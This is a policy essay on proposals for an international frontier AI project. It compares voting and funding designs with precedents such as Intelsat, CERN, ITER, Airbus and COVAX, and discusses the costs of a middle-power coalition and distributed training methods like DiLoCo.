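International bodies are often slow, and a frontier developer has to make quick decisions about training runs, security incidents and new releases. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day. This would speed up decisions, but other countries would lose part of what they would be joining for. For example, they could stop a model's release but could not make the project train one that works well in their languages.

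Brundage admits that a joint project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He suggests leaving private companies to do whatever they do better, and planning how to wind the project down if it fails. He also worries that a country with a secret AI programme might use its vote to delay everyone else. It could help, he suggests, if some decisions were made by randomly selected ordinary people with no stake in a rival programme.

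Concentrated power is a more serious objection. Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI when the US government suspended Fable 5, but a monopoly's customers would have nowhere comparable to go. A bad decision about what the monopoly's model should refuse to do would affect the whole world. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could concentrate power further. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading decisions about it among many people, as governments do when they regulate an electricity monopoly. The principle is sensible, but electricity regulators can rely on courts and police that the company does not control, and a project with the world's most capable AI might be harder to restrain.

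MacAskill shares some of these doubts. His main hesitations are concentrated power, bad decisions and the novelty of the arrangement. He also says he has become less keen on a joint project since he first wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

The plan's founding group also excludes most of humanity, since its nine countries have about 760 million people, a little over 9 per cent of the world's population. MacAskill calls his choice "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but believes the United States would not accept a much broader group. Americans would own more than four times as much of the project per person as people in the other founding countries. If the non-founding countries received all of the free 10 per cent and bought nothing, Americans would own over a hundred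 times as much per person as people there.

Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would be less unequal than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96, while share ownership around the world scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under either.

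### Whether an inspectorate should come first

Some AI safety campaigners consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They want a treaty banning the most dangerous kinds of AI development, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In their view, the world lacks enforcement and political will rather than research. They argue that a new laboratory would trail the leading companies and do little to change their behaviour, and that merging those companies would be much harder than setting up an inspectorate.

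This route has political support. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. An inspectorate would also require less of governments than a joint project, because no one would have to hand over a company or agree on how to divide its profits.

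The nuclear precedent doesn't settle whether an agency or a ban should come first. Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, and the main ban it now helps to enforce, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature eleven years later.

Hausenloy and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model could gain dangerous abilities during training, so testing only the finished model may be too late. They want a single laboratory to build such models, under constant oversight from inside. An inspectorate could partly meet this objection by monitoring large training runs as they happen, but it would need access to data centres that companies and governments guard closely.

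An inspectorate would also do little for fair access. It could make frontier AI safer for a country that has no model of its own, but the country would still depend on the same few suppliers, on the same terms. A plan from the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, addresses this by combining an inspectorate with a joint laboratory. Only countries that accepted inspection could import large numbers of chips, and the laboratory would share its models with other countries under the inspectorate's supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise combines an inspectorate with national regulation, a non-proliferation treaty and an American-led partnership of allies that would develop frontier AI.

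Whether a joint project needs inspection from the start depends on whether it would be a monopoly. MAGIC and "Intelsat for AGI" both require countries to stop large training runs outside the project, and few governments would do so without a way to check that others had stopped too. Inspection therefore has to start before the ban or together with it. EFAI does not require anyone else to stop, so its members can begin work in 2027 whether or not an inspectorate exists.

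## What earlier shared technology projects show

Governments have shared expensive or dangerous technologies before, and designs for a joint frontier AI project often borrow from those attempts. The six projects below had very different aims, but similar obstacles recur: one founder was far stronger than the rest, members wanted work in return for their money, early agreements needed renegotiating, and promises to share failed when supplies ran short.

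| Project | Purpose | Members | Money | Decision rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of atomic energy | Open to all UN members | None raised | No veto over punishments | Never took effect |
| CERN, 1954 | Shared physics laboratory | 12 European states, later about two dozen | Over 1 billion Swiss francs a year | One vote per state | Discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 |
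| Intelsat, 1964 | Global satellite network | 19 listed founders, 139 members by 1996 | First estimate of $200 million | Votes by share | Global coverage in 1969, privatised in 2001 |
| ITER, 2006 | Experimental fusion reactor | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States | Over $22 billion, largely paid in parts | Consensus on the main decisions | Operation with full fusion fuel due in 2039 |
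| Airbus, 1970 | Airliners to rival American ones | France and West Germany, then Spain and Britain | Over $22 billion in launch aid by 2018 | Agreement among national partners | First operating profit in 1990, more deliveries than Boeing in 2003 |
| COVAX, 2020 | Covid vaccines for all countries | Deliveries to 146 economies | Over $10 billion from donors | Doses shared by population at first | 910 million doses in 2021, against a target of 2 billion |

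### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere. Violators would face automatic punishment, which no state could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one.

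The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and set up controls afterwards, which would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Baruch Plan reversed that order, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its weapons programme while the Americans kept their stockpile.

Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American proposal at the end of December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a dispatch by Kihss (1946) reprinted in the collection *1946*. The vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. A history by the US Department of Energy describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

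Baruch's manner did not help. Time's *The Inflexibles* described him as treating the slightest suggested change as an outrage. But a more tactful delegate would probably have failed too. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe a deal was possible or even desirable.

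A frontier AI monopoly such as MAGIC or "Intelsat for AGI" would face the same problem with the order of steps, since other countries would have to stop large training runs while the project continued its own. China would be in roughly the Soviet Union's position in 1946, except that China already has strong models.

The AI case is harder in other ways. The American government owned its bombs and could offer to give them up without taking a product from anyone, whereas frontier models earn private companies a great deal of money. Atomic inspectors could look for mines and large factories, but a finished model is easy to hide, so AI inspectors would have to watch the chips instead.

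### Equal votes at CERN

CERN's members contribute according to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and Bulgaria less than a hundredth.

The richer members can accept this because they risk little by losing a vote. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so every member gets the findings whatever the council decides. The laboratory also has no commercial rival. Its largest particle collider started up in 2008, fourteen years after the council approved it, and was still the most powerful in the world.

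CERN is a good precedent for sharing the cost of large machines and for basic research on AI, but a poor one for building a product. A frontier laboratory that followed CERN's rule of publishing its results would have to release its models' weights, and countries that had paid nothing would get the same model as those that had paid billions. In 1993 CERN put the software for the World Wide Web, which a member of its staff had invented, into the public domain. Anyone could use the web, but much of the profit went to American companies.

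### How Intelsat reduced its founder's power

Intelsat is the closest precedent for a joint project with a commercial product and one dominant member, and MacAskill based his design on it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have developed the technology alone but shared it to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent AT&T, its dominant telephone company, from building a system that would serve mainly rich countries. European governments considered a rival network but did not have the technology, so they bargained for the best terms they could get.

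The first treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave the United States 61 of 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the Vatican 0.05. Members split the estimated $200 million cost in the same proportions, so the American contribution was $122 million and the Vatican's $100,000. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent of the votes between them, which kept the American share of the votes just above half.

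The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, as long as enough other members attended. Important decisions, such as the type of satellite or the price of using it, needed another 12.5 votes. The European members held 30.5 of the 39 non-American votes, so together they could block these decisions. The other founders (Australia, Canada and Japan) had only 8.5.

If a decision on the first global satellites, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, was deadlocked for 60 days, the number of extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly what Australia, Canada and Japan had together. Europe could delay the network and bargain over it but could not block it permanently, and the Americans always needed some foreign support. A frontier project could use a similar rule for urgent decisions, though 60 days is a long time in AI.

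The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the treaty was temporary. It required a conference on a permanent agreement, which the members hoped to have in force by January 1970. The new treaty took effect in February 1973, three years late. Members kept their old votes until then, so the United States benefited from the delay. The United States could also have blocked the new treaty, which needed the approval of members with two-thirds of the shares.

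The permanent treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), capped any governor's vote on the board at 40 per cent. A decision of substance passed if it was supported either by at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or by all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could block a decision under the first rule on its own, but it needed three other governors to join it to block one under the second.

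Under this treaty, each country's share followed its use of the satellites, so the American share shrank as other countries used them more. In 1996 it was 19 per cent, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. MacAskill's design, with 52 votes for the United States, is therefore closer to Intelsat's temporary arrangement than to its permanent one.

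Forethought reports that American negotiators of the satellite agreement expected their lead to narrow and willingly accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start. That trade may be less attractive to the United States in AI, where its lead in compute is still growing. However, the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for chips, whereas it did not need its allies' technology for satellites. If allies such as Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea want their votes to count in ten years, they would be wise to have the first treaty set the new voting rule and the date it takes effect, so that the United States cannot gain by stalling.

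### Service for the rest of the world

Intelsat brought most of the world into its network. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. By 1995 it had 135 members, but about 220 countries, territories and other entities used its satellites, according to the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996). Under the permanent treaty, all users paid the same rate for the same type of service, and all areas of the world were to have access without discrimination.

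The equal price applied only to the satellite link. National telephone companies, usually monopolies, bought the links and resold them. The OECD reports that European companies charged more than $6,000 a month for circuits that cost them less than $400. Their own costs on the ground are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference. Satellites accounted for less than a tenth of the total cost of the service, so a country also needed money for ground stations and telephone lines.

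Hosted AI could have the same weakness. Even if a joint project sold access to every government at the same price, a national reseller with no competitors could charge more than schools and small firms could afford. Countries without reliable electricity or internet connections would also benefit less.

Equal pricing became harder to sustain when private satellites and undersea cables arrived. Intelsat had to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, and its rules extended the cuts to routes serving poor countries, where it could have charged much more. Rich members lost interest in supporting it. Its managers also found governments' decisions too slow for the new market, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company.

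Many developing countries had feared that they would lose affordable service after privatisation. A US Treasury official told GAO in 1996 that no private company had ever refused to serve a country, which suggests that competition had made the treaty less necessary. But members kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to make sure the privatised company maintained worldwide service on equal terms.

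ITSO has struggled to do this. It reports in its *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) that the company paid it less than their agreement required and that it lacks a way to enforce the company's duties. It began arbitration in 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy prevented a final ruling. ITSO is a party to the dispute, so its version may be one-sided. Still, the arrangement was clearly flawed because the supervisor's budget depended on negotiations with the company it supervised. If a joint AI project might later sell its models to a company, its members should secure the supervisor's income before the sale.

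Intelsat is a weaker precedent for frontier AI when it comes to military use. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret communications, which left Intelsat free to serve ordinary customers. Frontier AI is harder to divide into civilian and military systems because a model that repairs a bank's software can also find software weaknesses for an army to exploit.

### Work in return for money

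Governments that contribute to a joint project usually want some of its contracts for their own companies. Intelsat's managers looked first for the best equipment at the best price. They tried to spread the work roughly in line with each member's share only when bids were comparable.

ITER's members contribute much of their share as reactor parts instead of money because each wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. The parts have to fit together at one site in France, so a late or faulty part from one member can delay the others, and the managers cannot easily give the work to another supplier.

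Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* somewhat overstates the delay when it reports that first operation moved to 2034, almost ten years later than planned. ITER (2024) explains that the earlier date, 2025, was for a brief, low-energy test, while the new date is for research with a more complete machine. It is better to compare the dates for full magnetic energy, which moved from 2033 to 2036, or for operation with the reactor's intended fuel, which moved from 2035 to 2039.

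ITER's cost has grown from about $5 billion to more than $22 billion, according to TechSpot, and the new schedule adds about €5 billion. These totals are uncertain because members do not pay a common price for the parts they supply. IFPiLM's *ITER's New Project Baseline* also notes this difficulty.

It is unclear how much of this is due to sharing out the work. In a presentation on the new schedule, Becoulet lists late deliveries and poor quality among the causes, but also problems with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Any first reactor of this size would probably have run late. The shared structure makes recovery slower, though. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), reported that the council had approved the costs up to 2028, but the approval was still subject to agreement from the members' governments.

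Fusion research can survive a four-year delay, but a frontier AI developer could not, because the compute used in leading training runs would grow 625-fold in that time if it kept increasing fivefold each year. ITER's membership is more encouraging, since China, Russia and the United States have all remained members despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But they have little reason to keep each other out, because a reactor that does not yet work gives none of them much commercial or military advantage.

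Airbus also divided its work by country and succeeded. France made the cockpit, control systems and part of the fuselage of its first aircraft, the A300. The British government withdrew before the launch, and West Germany took on a larger role, as Airbus' *Our History* recounts. The British company Hawker Siddeley still made the wings because it was the best at making them. The partners thus put skill ahead of matching each country's share of the work to its funding. Airbus also faced a market test that ITER lacks, since airlines could have bought from Boeing if the A300 had been bad.

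Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after its launch, and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy, puts government launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018. Governments lent this money on easier terms than banks would have offered and were repaid as aircraft sold, so the true subsidy was smaller than this total. Airbus emphasises that the World Trade Organization did not prohibit the loans and counted them as subsidies only where the interest was below market rates. In the same rulings, the WTO found that Boeing had lost sales because of European support.

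Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" can point out that the countries behind Airbus overcame an American lead in a difficult commercial technology. But most attempts of this kind went badly, and Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* calls Europe a graveyard of failed national champions. Airbus also had advantages that an AI developer would lack. An airliner can sell for decades with occasional updates, while a frontier model is soon outdated. Airbus's launch aid over nearly half a century also came to less than the cost of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, though this comparison understates the aid because it doesn't adjust for inflation.

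### What scarcity did to COVAX

COVAX began in 2020, before anyone knew which Covid vaccines would work, as a programme for countries to buy vaccines together and share them. It aimed to deliver more than 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By 30 December it had delivered about 910 million, a third of them in December, according to Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022).

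Rich countries got most of the early doses because they had ordered them directly. Their governments had money available in 2020 and could afford to order several vaccines before knowing which would work. COVAX had to raise money from donors first, so it ordered later. Its rules also let members make their own deals with manufacturers, and countries such as Canada ordered enough for their populations several times over while supporting COVAX. A government that had waited for its equal share would have had to explain to its voters why people in other countries were getting vaccinated first.

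An export ban made things worse for COVAX, which relied heavily on the Serum Institute, a manufacturer in India. When infections rose there in 2021, the Indian government stopped the company from exporting its vaccines, and COVAX's contract with the company was of little use against that order. COVAX then cut its target for the year to 930 million doses, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Delivers One Billionth COVID-19 Vaccine*.

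COVAX did a lot of good despite the delay. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses and prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths in lower-income economies, according to Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that helped run it. In those economies, 57 per cent of people had received two doses, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. The gap with rich countries was larger, since the world average includes poorer ones. COVAX roughly met its original dose target two years late, and its doses made up only about a seventh of the 13.5 billion given worldwide (Down To Earth, *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year-end*, 2023).

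The Indian ban closely resembles the American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In each case a government put what it saw as an urgent danger at home ahead of foreign users, and it could do so because the supplier was within its jurisdiction. A government could override a promise of access to a frontier model in the same way, whether a company or a joint project made it.

Unlike vaccine doses, the weights of an AI model can be copied at almost no cost, so a developer can give them to another country and still have them. Chips are much more like doses. A joint project that ran short of chips, as Moonshot did in July 2026, would have to decide whose users to serve first. Members that had paid for the chips would probably expect to come before countries that had paid nothing. A promise to serve those countries would be more reliable if it reserved a definite amount of computing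 capacity for them before the shortage began, preferably at sites in several countries.

### The head start of private companies

The founders of the earlier projects rarely had to take a technology away from companies that already led the market. The American government developed the atomic bomb, and CERN and ITER began with research that no company could sell. Airbus faced established private rivals but only competed with them. COVAX bought doses from private manufacturers without trying to own the vaccines themselves.

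Intelsat came nearest to displacing a private leader. AT&T had told American regulators in 1960 that it planned a global satellite system, but Congress acted in 1962, before the company had one in service. AT&T also needed the government's cooperation because the government controlled every American rocket that could launch the satellites. OpenAI, by contrast, already sells its models around the world, and American AI developers don't depend on any government for a comparable step. The US government could regulate these companies or buy them, but they already have products, investors and a great deal of political influence.

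A joint project could instead hire one of the leading developers, as MacAskill proposes. Intelsat is a partial precedent, since outside companies built its satellites but the members owned them. Under the 1964 treaty, contractors generally had to disclose inventions made with Intelsat's money, and members could use them in the satellite system without paying royalties. Intelsat's managers tried to secure fair terms for technology that a contractor already owned.

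An AI developer would find such terms much harder to accept. Its existing methods and models are most of what it has to sell, and the project's first model would almost certainly build on them. The contract would have to specify who owns the new weights and whether the developer may sell its own models in competition with the project's.

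## What it would take for a coalition of middle powers to reach the frontier

A joint project could hire an established developer, but nearly all the leading ones are American or Chinese. Middle powers that wanted to be independent of both countries would have to build their own developer. They would start well behind the leaders and would need American chips to catch up. Plans for doing this would cost from about €30 billion to $500 billion, largely because they make different assumptions about what reaching the frontier requires.

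### The Oxford Blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2025) rates four ways a middle power could get frontier AI.

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier | Protects sovereignty | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly, several months behind and open to restriction | No | Yes, at low initial cost |
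| Adopt open models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back a national champion | Partly, with scattered efforts | Partly, since it may need foreign owners | No, every country pays for the same things |
| Form a multinational partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes, through shared costs |

The first two strategies look better in late 2026 than they do in this table. Foreign customers can usually buy the ordinary version of a new closed model on the day of its release, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind. But the June 2026 suspension supports the table's low sovereignty rating for imported models.

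The case for a partnership rests on pooling compute, talent and data. For compute, the memo lists Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, a large French machine due in 2026, and five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues think countries could probably produce a frontier model within a few years if they coordinated this capacity, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. The timetable has since slipped. The European Union did not invite bids for the gigafactories until July 2026, so few are likely to be running in 2027. Jupiter has only about 3 per cent of the computing power of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle.

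The memo's main figure on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. The count includes people born in Europe or India who have spent their careers in California, so it measures how many have ties elsewhere and is weak evidence of how many would move. Abecassis and colleagues believe that good salaries, plenty of compute and a public mission could bring many of them back.

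Most training data is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to write, label and correct examples, and coalition members could share that cost. Some of their companies might also license data that American developers cannot get, such as industrial records.

Abecassis and colleagues do not expect the partnership to match American spending. They want it to concentrate on a few promising research directions, especially reliability, which banks, hospitals and governments need before they can hand important work to AI. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier with less money.

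### How much a frontier programme costs

In the memo's projection, the cost of a leading training run rises from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. The calculation starts with the $480 million estimate for Grok 4 and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the average growth rate from 2016 to 2024. The cost of a leading chip cluster grows more slowly, by a factor of 1.9 a year, from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

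Real clusters already cost much more than projected. The projection for 2026 is $5.7 billion, but Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion. This is partly because the projection covers only chips, servers and networking. If buildings and cooling made up a quarter of Amazon's bill, the equipment still cost about $26 billion, more than the projection for 2028.

The figure for a single training run is harder to check because developers rarely publish what they spend. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent the Colossus cluster from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A three-month run using the whole cluster would cost $3.75 billion in rent, compared with the memo's $1.1 billion for 2026. Anthropic probably uses some of those chips to serve customers or run experiments, so a run could cost considerably less. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that other forecasts are far higher,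 including a forecast of $5–10 billion per run by 2026 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also warn that their method has significant limitations.

A single run is only part of the cost of joining the frontier, and two other plans try to estimate the total. *CERN for AI*, a proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, budgets €31.5 billion over three years for a European institute. In *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay written during the June suspension, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates about $500 billion over four years. Leicht doubts that any group of governments will spend this much. He offers the essay as a plan for those who believe in the idea, and also to show sceptics why it would fail.

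| Item | Juijn and colleagues, three years | Leicht, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and data centres | €24.5 billion | $275–300 billion |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | None | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid | €1.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | None | $25 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the project's own work | None | $3 billion |
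| Keeping political support | None | $80 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion | None |
| Total | €31.5 billion | $486–511 billion |

Chips and data centres account for more than half of the gap between the two totals. Juijn and colleagues priced 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, or 400,000 chips. Leicht wants 3 million chips of the same generation, seven and a half times as many, because his benchmark is the compute that one large American developer has already scheduled. He also expects each installed chip to cost more, between $92,000 and $100,000 compared with about €61,000, because the project would have little experience of building data centres and would bid against American companies.

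The two plans also date from different stages of the race. Juijn and colleagues wrote when xAI had only just begun to use a cluster of 100,000 chips. Their institute would have had the computing power of roughly 900,000 H100s, but OpenAI was using nearly twice that by December 2025. Leicht's project would have the equivalent of nearly 7 million H100s, four times OpenAI's total at that date. Even this could be too little, because if OpenAI's compute doubles every year, it will reach the same level at the end of 2027, long before a four-year project could be finished.

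Pay explains another large part of the difference. Both plans call for about 3,000 staff. Juijn and colleagues assume average pay of €500,000 a year, while Leicht allows about $3.3 million each for most of his staff. He thinks the project would have to match in cash what American developers pay in shares. He also adds $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their current employers.

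Leicht says his numbers could be wrong by a lot, and some of them don't add up. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year, but their pay over four years would total only $3–5 billion. His $3 billion for electricity would run 5 gigawatts of data centres for only about one year at the price Juijn and colleagues assume. These errors partly cancel out, and neither is large enough to change the overall picture.

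The $80 billion for political support has no equivalent in the cheaper plan. It would pay for electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and dividends for people who lose out from AI. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes", though he notes that governments were already considering some of these measures.

Juijn and colleagues advise Europe against trying to beat American companies with the same approach. Their institute would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy. Leicht considers this a long shot, because a developer with far more compute would probably find any better method first. The history of AI offers some support for both views, since new methods have often come from small groups and the companies with the most chips have usually profited from them. A government might reasonably pay €31.5 billion for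 this kind of research, but it could not count on the research to replace a frontier model that another country had cut off.

A fourth proposal, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), has a narrower product. In it, the computer scientist Joshua Tan and three colleagues call for an international frontier laboratory with public and private owners. The laboratory would carry out pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and publish the resulting base models for anyone to train further. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan estimate that national laboratories and companies near the frontier could then move up to 70 per cent of their pretraining money to later stages and to products. Members would avoid much duplicated work, but the savings would not cover the cost of the laboratory. If ten companies each freed $200 million a year, the total would be $2 billion,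 less than half a per cent of Leicht's budget.

The richest middle powers could afford even the largest plan. Its $500 billion cost, spread over four years, is $125 billion a year, or about half a per cent of the combined annual output of the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht compares the cost to the special debt packages Germany has taken on by itself. The spending would continue after that. American developers pay for each new model largely with investors' money and the income from earlier models, but the coalition would have few customers at first. Leicht expects member governments to subsidise the developer for the foreseeable future, and perhaps to steer their own companies towards its models.

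### Training one model in several countries

Each member would want some of the data centres on its own territory, so the project might have to train a single model in several countries at once. This is difficult because the sites have to exchange so much data.

In ordinary data-parallel training, every group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. At each step, each group calculates how its weights should change to reduce its errors. The groups then exchange these changes, average them, and apply the same update. This keeps the copies identical, but every group has to wait for the slowest one and for the exchange to finish.

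The wait for data between training steps is short inside a data centre, but between countries it can be long enough to make training impractical. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending that much data over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If the chips compute for ten seconds at each step and then wait for the transfer, they are idle for 94 per cent of the time.

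A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", solves most of this problem by making the exchanges rare. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, sets out the procedure. All the sites start with the same weights, θ. Each site m trains alone for H steps on its own data and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ. The sites then average how far they have moved:

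Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

where M is the number of sites. In the simplest version, the new shared weights are θ − Δ, which is just the average of all the copies. DiLoCo gets better results by treating Δ as a direction to move in and adding momentum, so that changes which keep pointing the same way build up over successive rounds.

If the sites exchange weights every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then spend 160 seconds on the transfer, which adds about 3 per cent to the training time, or could add 6 per cent if they also have to wait for the averaged weights to come back. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of this delay. It sends the model in pieces at different times while training continues, and rounds each number to 4 bits instead of 16. The exchange then needs less than one gigabit per second, about what a fast home connection provides.

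Training can also tolerate an imperfect connection. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates. Missing 2 per cent of the exchanges made little measurable difference. These results come from a neural network with only 22,000 parameters, and a large language model might be more sensitive late in its training.

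When sites exchange updates less often, their copies of the model drift apart, which can make the final model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) tested this on a small language model using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text. With two sites, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged at every step, 35.4 at every 128 steps and 36.4 at every 512. With four sites, exchanging every 128 steps gave slightly better results than exchanging at every step, so the penalty is not consistent. It may also shrink with scale, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, worked better as models grew and in some settings beat ordinary training.

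Google's newest version can also keep training when sites fail. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that was offline catches up when it returns. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, ordinary training used 40 per cent of its chip time for useful work, even when it could drop failed groups and carry on. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 per cent. The researchers used only thousands of real chips, so the gain at full scale is a prediction. In a coalition, this design would let the run continue if one country had a power cut or its government disconnected its site.

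### The largest runs so far

Most public attempts to train a model across distant sites have connected small groups of chips over the ordinary internet. The largest documented attempt produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at most 20 participants contributed at any time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. To keep each update small, they sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded them to 2 bits, and carried the rest over to later rounds. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, compared with about 82 per cent in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a model with 10 billion parameters.

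The resulting model, Covenant-72B, was roughly as good as models of its size trained in a single data centre. Lidin and colleagues compared it with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained conventionally on slightly more text. Covenant-72B scored higher on three of seven tests and lower on four, mostly by a few points. It was also competitive with Meta's Llama 2 70B, but that model came out in 2023 and was far below the frontier by 2026.

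The main doubt is therefore scale. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of text, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a two-hundredth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, published before Covenant-72B came out, estimated that earlier runs of this kind used a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as Grok 4. According to the newsletter Import AI's (2026) summary of Epoch AI's analysis, such runs will probably never match the frontier in compute but could become far larger than they are now.

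A coalition of governments would have an easier task than these volunteers, because it could connect a few very large data centres with dedicated fibre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google's method as a way to train future generations of models across distant data centres. Juijn and colleagues recommend between one and five campuses and warn strongly against giving every member a share of the chips. DiLoCo weakens their technical argument, which assumed that chips far apart could not communicate fast enough. Their practical argument remains, because each site still needs enough chips to train a complete copy of the model at a useful speed. Twenty countries with 20,000 chips each would find that much harder than four with 100,000 each.

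The first results of Project Tapestry, an international attempt at shared training, show the problems that unequal partners can face. The AI Alliance, a non-profit with more than 200 member organisations, launched the project in April 2026. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes two trials across India, Australia and the United States in which the sites exchanged weights but kept their training data at home. Merging the models half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more chips and a better connection than the Australian one, so it finished its data early and received only a couple of updates from its partner. When one site lost its connection, the other could continue training.

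The penalty in the Tapestry trials was much larger than in the tests of DiLoCo, perhaps because the sites used different data and merged only a few times. The full penalty for training across borders may therefore go beyond the 3 per cent delay in the worked example. It would be sensible for a coalition to run a test with realistic differences in hardware between its members before it decides where to build.

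### Whether the United States would sell the chips

All of these plans depend on American-designed chips, and Washington could refuse to license their sale. Leicht thinks it might well do so if it already restricted frontier models, since it would make little sense to withhold models from the coalition but sell it the chips to build its own. He sees Nvidia as the coalition's best protection because the company wants many customers and has influence with the Trump administration. Officials might also tolerate the sales because they don't expect the project to succeed.

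If that failed, the coalition could threaten to retaliate by withholding ASML's lithography machines for printing chips, along with raw materials and, if Japan and South Korea joined, memory chips. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield". The coalition would ask the United States only to keep selling chips, and the threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the coalition.

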